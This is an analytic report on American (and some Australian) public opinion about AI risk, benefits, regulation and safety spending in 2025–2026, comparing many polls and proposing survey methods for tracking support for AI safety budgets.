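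Americans were also more afraid of people misusing AI than of AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose harm by humans using AI and 33% chose harm by autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in a mid-September YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. CBS had asked about job losses before and calls that concern long-standing, but gives no earlier results for either kind of harm.

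YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid change, based on a poll for the Economist from 18 to 21 September. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Concern could have risen even though Quinnipiac found no change, because people may see AI's risks as more serious for the world without expecting more harm in their own lives. But the YouGov poll was opt-in, so the rise still needs to be confirmed with a random sample.

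National averages can also hide differences between parties. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. If Democrats became more worried over the summer and Republicans less, the national result could stay flat, as it did when the views of Pew's age groups diverged.

A panel could detect such movements better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, then reinterviewed 1,241 of them in June and July as part of a sample of 1,320, repeating some of its questions about AI. The second wave ended on 19 July, within days of the break-in, so a third could show who changed their minds afterwards. Jones's daily survey could help show when views changed.

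### What benefits do people expect?

The share of Americans with a positive view of AI in 2026 ranged from 9% to 42%, depending on the question.

| Question | Positive | Negative | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: excited or concerned | 9% | 52% | 37% |
| Pew, February: effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | 31% |
| YouGov, April: effects on society | 31% | 46% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac, September: good or harm in daily life | 34% | 53% | none reported |
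| Ipsos, October: good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | none reported |

People chose the positive answer more often when there was no obvious middle answer, so Pew's 9% doesn't mean that only 9% of Americans expect AI to do any good. In every case, more people chose the negative answer than the positive one.

Enthusiasm has clearly fallen since 2021. The "more excited" share in Pew's series has halved, and among adults under 30 it dropped from 25% to 11%. More recent changes are less clear. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the share of YouGov respondents who expected AI to have positive effects on society rose from 26% to 31%, which could be due to chance.

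Americans tend to expect less harm to themselves than to society. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 31% expected one on them personally. In the October Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but respondents split 50% to 49% on whether it was good or bad for them.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked about risks and benefits separately, which helps explain the difference. They surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, using five-step scales. About 49% put the risk to society in the top two steps, but only 24% put the risk to themselves there. For benefits, both figures were about 25%. People seem to think they will escape some of the harm, but not that they will gain more than others.

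**Medicine.** Most people in the September CBS poll thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Americans are less sure about AI in ordinary care. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found them divided over its impact on health care. In YouGov's April poll, 22% said AI was already better than professionals at diagnosing medical conditions. Asked about ten years from now, 31% expected it to be better and about a third expected it still to be worse. As with biotechnology, opinion seems to depend on how AI is used, in this case whether it is finding a drug or treating a patient.

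**Work.** CBS reported that more workers thought AI would make their jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 32% thought AI would make American workers more productive and 31% less productive, compared with 27% and 32% in June 2025. These changes are too small to count as a trend.

**Daily life.** In the October Ipsos poll, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, almost the same share as saw a high risk of extinction. The benefits look much larger among people who use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users reported a benefit.

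Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the question in between. Concern about AI in daily life did not fall over the same period, which so far counts against the idea that people will worry less about AI once they have tried it.

Frequent users may be more worried about the worst outcomes. In YouGov's second April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Yet in June 2025, 51% of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27% expected a negative one. Some of the worry among frequent users could come from careless respondents who say that they use AI often and that they worry about everything. It could also be sincere, because people who see how capable AI is may expect both more benefit and more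 harm from it.

Young adults give similarly mixed answers about the economy. In a May 2026 YouGov poll for the Economist, they were more likely than older people to believe AI would create economic gains for everyone, and more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on.

It's hard to tell from middle answers how many people expect both large benefits and large harms, because people who expect almost no effect can also call the two equal. Eom and colleagues' separate ratings are more useful. About 86% of their respondents rated AI at least somewhat risky for society, and 75% rated it at least somewhat beneficial. These shares add up to 161%, so at least 61% of respondents must have given both answers.

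The same arithmetic gives only a wide range for the share of people who expect both large risks and large benefits. With 49% choosing the top two steps for risk and about 25% choosing the top two for benefit, the overlap could be anything from zero to a quarter of the population. Researchers can find the true figure by counting the respondents who chose a high rating on both questions. Repeating that count in each wave would show whether the public is becoming more divided about AI or more ambivalent.

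## What do people want governments to do, and how firm is it?

About two-thirds of Americans want the government to regulate AI more than it does, and the share seems to have grown a little between 2025 and 2026. It's much less clear what they would give up for more regulation. AI ranked well below prices and health care among voters' priorities in October 2026, although it had climbed quickly since the summer.

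### Has support for regulation grown?

Navigator Research is a polling project run by two American firms, with advisers mostly from progressive groups and trade unions. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported that 60% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI in December 2025. In October 2026 the figure was 66%, and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026).

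The December poll had 1,000 respondents, and Navigator Research's *Political and Economic Landscape in the Congressional Battleground* (2026) gives about 1,000 interviews as the usual size of a wave. If the October wave was that large, a change must exceed 4.2 points to be statistically significant, or 5.2 points with a design effect of 1.5. The six-point rise exceeds both thresholds, so it is probably real, but the true rise could be from about 1 to 11 points. Navigator uses opt-in samples, for which these margins are only a rough guide.

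Quinnipiac's random samples show the same trend. The share who said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll. *Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust, new poll finds* reports a margin of error of 3.3 points for the March poll. If the earlier poll was equally precise, the threshold is about 4.2 points, so this rise narrowly exceeds it too. Part of the rise came from a drop in the share with no opinion, from 16% to 13%. Among those who gave an opinion, dissatisfaction rose only from 82% to 85%.

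The third series is a panel, reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In February and March, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so in June and July. If the two surveys are treated as separate samples, the change could be anything from a two-point fall to a seven-point rise. Comparing only the 1,241 people who answered both times narrows the range to between a fall of 0.3 points and a rise of 7.1, which still just includes no change. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The panel could therefore detect a large shift in opinion, and there wasn't one on regulation.

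### How fast should AI develop?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, with poll estimates ranging from 57% to 71%. In January 2026, six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% thought AI was advancing too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% from a YouGov poll in May, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports 64% from an AP-NORC poll in October.

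These differences probably come mostly from the pollsters' methods. In Blue Rose's poll, 15% were unsure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's picked an answer. Among people who gave a view, 67% chose "too fast" in Blue Rose's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on what other options people are given. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When a Politico poll in September 2026 asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, which offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful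 systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who support a pause would apparently settle for slower development.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Americans want more AI regulation but doubt the government can provide it. In January 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and Fox News says this has hardly changed since 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that Democrats and independents are similarly sceptical, while Republicans are divided.

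This may be why so many people favour outside experts. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 33% a new federal agency. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

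One poll seems to contradict this. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) found that 43% of voters thought the companies should be responsible for AI safety, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. But responsibility can mean a duty to make the product safe rather than the power to write the rules. People hold carmakers responsible for faulty brakes without wanting them to set the safety standards. In a September Quinnipiac poll, only 24% of Americans said they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

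### Does support survive when a question names a cost?

It is easy to support regulation when a question mentions no downside, so several pollsters have asked about tradeoffs. The Gallup survey, co-sponsored by a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a choice between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026) reported a question that contrasted protecting the public with promoting innovation.

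| Poll | Cost named | For safety or regulation | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Fox, December 2025 (Balara) | Losing ground to China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Less innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | None | 66% | 12% |
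| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | None | 68% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | None | 74% | 13% |

Questions that mention a downside of regulation get more support than those that don't, but this can't mean that the downside makes regulation more appealing. Navigator and Annenberg asked whether people wanted more than the government does now, and someone content with the present rules would say no. The same person could tell Gallup that the rules should stay. Only a split ballot that mentions the downside to half of the sample could show what difference it makes.

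About two-thirds of the public think AI is moving too fast, so for them slower development is also a benefit of safety rules. Falling behind China is a better test of how firm their support is, because many people do care about it. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% would keep the safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, at least 59% must have held both views. Some of them may be willing to risk the American lead, while others may not expect the rules to endanger it.

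AP-NORC's October poll asked people to rate goals separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and just under half said the same about competing with China. So most people put safety first when someone mentions China. It is not known whether they would still do so after reading a concrete account of what losing the lead to China might involve.

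### What can forced choices show?

A forced-choice question makes people pick between two policies, so they can't approve of both. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used this method with 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June. Its three main questions compared mandatory safety and security standards, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, and no regulation.

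| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Overall, respondents preferred standards to either a ban or no regulation, and preferred a ban to no regulation. Support for the ban depended heavily on the alternative, with 63% choosing it over no regulation but only 21% choosing it over standards. The institute concludes that people who chose the ban over no regulation were mostly rejecting the lack of rules, which seems right. Support for banning local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with AI rules.

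The institute, an advocacy group, wrote both sides of each choice. It described standards as a way to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, and no regulation as putting all responsibility for illegal activity on users. An opponent of regulation would have written the second description differently, perhaps by warning that premature rules delay new medicines. The 78% to 8% result therefore partly reflects how the institute worded the options.

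Other pairings were closer to the real debate. The leading AI companies signed voluntary safety principles with President Trump in September 2026, so the current alternative to mandatory rules is voluntary ones. When the institute asked people to choose between voluntary and required government review of the most capable models, 22% chose voluntary review and 65% chose required review. Company-led standards got 24%, against 62% for government-led ones. These alternatives roughly halved the lead for stronger government oversight, but it was still about 40 points.

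The institute's highest figure is the 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. This is weaker evidence because the agree-or-disagree statement named no drawback and offered no alternative. A forced choice does offer an alternative, but it doesn't measure how strongly people feel or how much they would pay.

### What do people choose when several things vary at once?

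Real regulation combines several measures, and people may like some and dislike others. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a *conjoint experiment* to separate people's views of each measure. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using samples with quotas for age, gender and education.

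Respondents saw two invented proposals side by side, chose one and rated both. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these three features independently, so a proposal could, for example, put safety first but give authority to firms. If people choose safety-first proposals more often, averaged over all the combinations, the priority on safety must be the reason.

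Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often, roughly 56% of the time against 44%. If random assignment gave both proposals the same objective in half of the pairs, safety won about 62% of the remaining pairs. That is a clear preference, but much less one-sided than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Respondents had other features to weigh, and some probably clicked without much thought. Still, direct questions may overstate the preference for safety.

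The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong as the preference for safety, and they varied more. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. People favoured government authority for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. In China, even the preference for safety was not statistically significant.

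Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Fox's May poll fits this, with 51% for coordinating with other countries and 49% for acting independently.

The experiment can't show how much innovation people would give up for safety, because "innovation" and "safety" were each all or nothing. A later version could replace these labels with amounts, such as a one-year or five-year delay to new medical uses, to find where support drops. The experiment would also need repeating, since the researchers expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects.

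### How much does AI matter to voters?

Legislators can safely ignore what two-thirds of the public wants if nobody votes on the issue. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They want to mobilise the public on AI risk and argue that warnings about extinction are a poor way to do it.

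Their evidence includes a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They also note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings. Searches rose in late August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to AI.

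The test is useful to a campaigner choosing an advertisement, but it can't establish that existential risk will never influence voters. Responding to a message in a survey isn't the same as going to a meeting or changing a vote. The test also came before the Hugging Face break-in, which gave people a concrete example of the danger.

Priorities have since changed quickly. Navigator Research asks voters to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on.

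| Wave | Chose AI among their top five |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

With 1,000 people per wave and a design effect of 1.5, each step is too large to be easily explained by chance. Salience can evidently rise from a low level within weeks. The share naming AI tripled, while support for more regulation rose by only a tenth.

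The cause is harder to identify because security incidents, the companies' warnings, disputes over data centres and the midterm campaign all came in the same few months. In October, 44% put safety and security among their two main concerns about AI, compared with 35% for the economy. But the safety and security category combined scams and cyberattacks with threats to humanity, so the result doesn't show that extinction had become a voting issue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters leaned towards economic disruption over loss of human control when they had to choose between the two concerns.

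AI was not near the top either. In Navigator's October poll, 61% chose the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% health care, while AI was level with crime and taxes. Far fewer people would probably have named AI without a list to choose from. If the reaction to Three Mile Island is a guide, some of the rise will fade unless more incidents follow.

### Are the parties moving apart?

In most polls, majorities of both parties want more regulation, though Democrats are more likely to want it. Several polls published since the summer show partisan gaps of around 20 points, including a Reuters/Ipsos poll on stricter rules, reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, and a poll of likely voters in Georgia, reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026). The Program for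 Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a gap of only six points on a question about a new federal agency.

| Date | Poll and question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gallup (Vigers and Lall): keep safety rules even if slower | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| December 2025 | Navigator (Russell and colleagues): more regulation | 63% | 59% | 4 |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
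| April 2026 | Verasight: significant regulation | 65% | 51% | 14 |
| May 2026 | Fox News: protect the public over innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute: standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| July 2026 | Program for Public Consultation: new federal agency | 85% | 79% | 6 |
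| October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos (CNA): stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| October 2026 | Navigator Research: more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| October 2026 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution: government should do more (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 21 |

Most of the variation in the table's party gaps comes from differences between the questions, rather than from the parties separating in the autumn. The gaps are small when people judge a specific proposal or choose between safety and speed. The largest gap is on Annenberg's question about whether the government has done too little, and Republicans may be reluctant to say that about an administration of their own party. If so, that gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

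Only Navigator and Annenberg have repeated a question here, and their results differ. Navigator's gap between the parties grew from four points to 13, almost entirely because support rose by 11 points among Democrats. That rise is probably real, but the change in the gap is less certain. With about 400 people from each party per wave, the change would have to exceed nine points to be distinguishable from chance, even before allowing for weighting, and it is exactly nine. Annenberg's gap narrowed from 24 points to 22, which could easily be chance. The two results are compatible if the parties began to diverge after July, when Annenberg's second wave ended.

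Views on the left and right may diverge. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians whose beliefs about AI's economic effects correlated with their politics. The researchers warn that politicians could exploit these differences. By mid-September, Trump had rejected limits on AI development and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. In that month's Politico poll, 58% of people on the left wanted a pause, compared with 44% on the right.

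Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, stresses how little the parties differ on AI compared with other issues. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes an Annenberg question on whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. The parties were 65 points apart on AI regulation, which is still a large gap, and 75 or 76 points apart on immigration, inflation and the economy. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology had no effect on support for regulation, but they pooled seven countries, which could hide a division in the United States.

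Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In December 2025, 23% of voters trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more. When Fox News (2026) made voters choose between the parties in April, Democrats led 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error. In AP-NORC's October poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, including roughly three in ten of each party's supporters.

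## How can views on AI safety spending be tracked?

Pollsters could track views on AI safety spending by borrowing methods from other subjects. Americans have answered the same questions about spending on crime, schools and defence since 1973, and economists have long asked people what they would pay for cleaner air or safer roads. Support for regulating AI doesn't show whether people would pay to make it safer, and no pollster appears to have asked the public the same question about AI safety budgets twice, so there is no trend to report.

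### Four ways to ask

| Method | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Too much or too little | Is the government spending too much, too little or about the right amount on preventing serious harm from AI? |
| Dividing a budget | The government has $100 million for preventing disasters. How would you divide it among AI, pandemics, cyberattacks, floods and nuclear accidents? |
| Paying a tax | A programme to test powerful AI systems before release would cost your household $50 a year in extra tax. Would you vote for or against it? |
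| Acceptable risk | What is the highest chance of an AI disaster in the next ten years that you would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI? |

The "too much or too little" format comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Interviewers tell people that none of the country's problems can be solved "easily or inexpensively", then ask about a list of budget areas. Researchers often summarise the answers as net support, the share who say "too little" minus the share who say "too much".

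The weakness of this format is that respondents can call for more spending without considering trade-offs. Someone can say "too little" is spent on schools, hospitals, police and AI safety, and then ask for lower taxes. The International Social Survey Programme, which asks a similar question in many countries, reminds people that "much more" spending might require a tax increase.

The name given to a spending program also strongly affects answers. In the mid-1980s, the General Social Survey asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". No more than about a quarter said the country spent too little on welfare, but more than 60% said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. "AI safety" could mean anything from preventing human extinction to stopping chatbots from swearing, so pollsters should say what the money is for.

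When people divide a fixed budget, they can give more to one purpose only by giving less to another. But they tend to start from an even split and adjust it too little, so the result depends on how many purposes are listed. With five purposes, AI safety would start at about $20 million of the $100 million. If the pollster split pandemics into natural and engineered ones, AI safety would start at about $17 million, even if opinions of it hadn't changed. The list should therefore stay the same in every wave, and randomly giving some respondents a different list would show how much the choice of list affects the answers.

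The tax question comes closest to a real decision, but the payment is still hypothetical. In a 2001 review of experiments, the economists John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. In 1993, a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended that surveys ask people to vote yes or no on a programme at a stated cost, and remind them what else they could do with the money. A pollster can ask random groups about different amounts. If 60% would vote for the AI programme at $20 a year, 50% at $50 and 25% at $200, the typical household would pay about $50, before any correction for overstatement.

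The amount people say they would pay for AI safety may barely depend on what the money would achieve. In an American study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to save migrating birds from oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A pollster could test for this with AI by telling a random half of the sample that a programme would cut the risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and the other half that it would cut the risk from 2% to 1.9%. If both halves were equally willing to pay, their answers would probably reflect general approval of AI safety rather than how much they value a particular reduction in risk.

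Pictures can help survey respondents take the size of a risk reduction into account. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham found in 2001 that the amount people would pay rose roughly in proportion to the reduction when they saw the chance of death as coloured dots in a large grid, but not when they saw no picture.

Asking about acceptable risk avoids money but relies on people understanding small probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Answers about how much risk is acceptable may be just as unstable. "None" is also an easy answer if the question doesn't say what people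 would have to give up. It's safer to describe two options, each with a stated risk and benefit, and let people choose.

For a long series, the "too much or too little" question is probably the best choice. It takes a few seconds to ask, and the pollster can compare the answers with decades of answers about other budgets. A tax question in every second or third wave would show whether people still support the spending if it raises their taxes.

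### Why "too little" can fall when nobody cares less

A person who says the government spends too little is comparing what they want with what they think it spends now. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien expressed this as an equation in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995):

R = P* − P

The survey measures R, the difference between the amount of spending people want (P*) and the amount they think they are getting (P). People stop asking for more money once they think spending has reached the level they want, even if that level hasn't changed, just as a thermostat turns the heating off once a room reaches the set temperature.

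In 1980, more than half of the General Social Survey's respondents said the United States spent too little on defence. By 1983, after large increases in the military budget, only about a quarter did. Wlezien found that public support for more spending tended to fall after budgets rose, both for defence and for a group of social programmes.

Suppose the government spends $1 billion a year on AI safety in 2026 and everyone knows it. Twenty percent of the public want it to spend $0.5 billion, 20% want $1 billion, 30% want $2 billion and 30% want $4 billion. By 2029 the budget has doubled to $2 billion. In both years, 55% of people say they are worried about AI. The table shows what a pollster would find in five situations.

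| Situation | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, budget of $1 billion | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2029, everyone has noticed the increase | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 2029, half of the public has noticed | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| 2029, nobody has noticed | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2029, everyone has noticed and wants twice as much as before | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If everyone has noticed the increase, the "too little" share halves even though worry hasn't changed and everyone wants the same budget as before. A headline saying the public had lost interest in AI safety would be wrong. An unchanged 60% is just as ambiguous, because people may not have heard about the new money, or may have heard and now want twice as much.

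To tell these situations apart, a pollster needs three more pieces of information in each wave:

- how worried people are about AI;
- whether they think spending on AI safety has risen, fallen or stayed the same;
- what the government actually spends, counted the same way each time.

Few people could name the current AI safety budget, so it's better to ask whether it should rise or fall. People can be badly wrong even about well-established budgets. In a 2015 Kaiser Family Foundation poll, Americans guessed on average that about a quarter of the federal budget went to foreign aid. When interviewers told them it was about 1%, the share who thought the country spent too much on it roughly halved. They still wanted the same level of spending but now had a more accurate idea of the current level.

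A pollster could run the same experiment for AI safety by telling a random half of the sample how much the government spends on it. The difference between the two halves would show how much of the "too little" share comes from wrong guesses about current spending. The trend should come from the half that isn't told, since the general public won't have been told either.

Over the next few years, the share of people who say too little is spent on AI safety will probably follow worry and news about accidents more closely than actual spending. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien found that the public responds to changes in spending mainly on issues it considers important. AI is becoming such an issue, but people may still not notice a line in a testing agency's budget. They are more likely to notice what AI companies say about their own safety work, so a survey should ask about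 government and company spending separately.

The same reasoning applies to regulation. If Congress passed a strict law and the share of Annenberg respondents who said the government had done too little fell from 68% to 40%, it would probably be because the law had satisfied people.

### What have surveys asked about AI safety?

Surveys of AI researchers come closest to showing a trend. The AI Impacts project surveys people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences, and asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 researchers a similar question in 2019.

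| Survey | Share who wanted more priority for AI safety |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 47% to 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | about 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 70% |

For 2016, Zhang and colleagues report 47% and AI Impacts has reported 49%, a difference too small to matter. The rise of about 20 points by 2019 is far too large to be chance. AI Impacts had 352 respondents in 2016, and even if only 100 of them had answered this question, a rise of about 11 points would have been statistically significant.

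But the definition of AI safety changed between those two surveys. In the 2016 survey, it meant research aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI, beyond any reduction in risk that comes from making systems more capable. Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Many engineers would want more of that whatever they thought about the risks. Zhang and colleagues warn that the change in definition may explain the difference in results.

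The later waves suggest that most of the rise was real. AI Impacts kept its original definition in 2022 and still found about 69%. In 2023 it also gave some respondents a version with an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. Answers to the two versions did not differ significantly, so *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* combines all 1,329. The one-point change from 2022 to 2023 could easily be chance.

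The rise is more striking in light of Wlezien's equation, because the field of AI safety grew considerably after 2016 and researchers were better placed than the public to notice. If they had wanted the same amount of safety research throughout, the share asking for more should have fallen. Either the amount they wanted grew faster than the field did, or newcomers to AI research were keener on safety than the researchers of 2016. The flat result from 2022 to 2023 is also compatible with the desired and actual amounts of safety research growing together.

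However, the question was about priority, not money, and included no cost. In the 2023 survey, 54% of respondents said the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people want rather than what they literally ask for) was very important or among the most important problems in the field. Yet respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. So some of the 70% might not support moving money from other AI research to safety. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' overview of its 2024 survey, gives no figure for safety research.

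For the public, the closest question on funding comes from an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,228 Americans in January 2025. Respondents said whether they supported an independent foundation to support the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. Support was 43%, with 18% opposed and 39% not sure, the highest "not sure" share of any question in the poll. When the same people chose between safety mandates for AI companies and no regulation, 73% chose the mandates and only 20% were unsure. Many people evidently have a view on whether AI companies should follow safety rules but not on how to fund the agency that would help write them.

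The NIST question is a weak measure of willingness to spend public money, because the foundation would accept private and philanthropic donations. Respondents were also told that NIST was "strapped for federal funding". In Wlezien's terms, this lowers P, the amount people think the government spends, and so makes them more likely to support extra funding.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults in September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Like "too little", this is a relative judgement, so the percentage could fall if companies did more or if people became less afraid. It also covers everything a company might do about safety, not just spending.

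### What risk would Australians accept?

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), run by the University of Queensland, includes some of the most useful questions about acceptable risk. The first wave surveyed 1,141 Australian adults in early 2024. Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes came first when respondents picked their top three priorities for the government's work on AI from a list. This shows that people wanted the government to act, but not how much they wanted it to spend.

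*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of the 933 respondents in the 2025 wave expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The risk of dying on a flight is about one in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. Noetel, one of the researchers, says that expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, which implies an average of at least 600,000 deaths a year.

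Comparing AI with planes gives people a familiar standard, which helps because they have trouble with tiny probabilities. But few respondents can have known the figure of one in 30 million, and many were probably thinking of an industry with strict rules and thorough accident investigations. The 94% is better evidence that Australians want that kind of oversight than that they would reject any higher risk. The question also didn't mention any cost, and few people seem likely to ask for AI to be less safe than a plane.

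Other questions in the survey did include a trade-off. About 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, while the rest presumably would accept it or weren't sure. A 1% risk is 300,000 times the risk of a single flight, so some of the people who wanted aviation-level safety may have been willing to accept far more danger in return for these benefits. The comparison is loose, because a flight lasts hours and an AI catastrophe could kill millions of people at once.

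These are good questions to repeat, preferably with a random half of the sample told that a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 5% to only 4%. If 80% of that half still supported the delay, the answers would reflect a general wish for caution rather than a judgement about the size of the risk.

SARA doesn't yet show a trend on any of this, because the main published results of its two waves come from different questions. With samples of this size, a change between waves would need to exceed about 4.3 points to be statistically significant, before allowing for weighting. Noetel uses the results to argue for AI-specific laws, such as mandatory testing, but SARA has no question about paying for testing with taxes.

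### What does a cost-benefit calculation recommend?

Economists can estimate how much a country should spend on AI safety without asking anyone about AI. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Charles Jones applied that figure to human extinction in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

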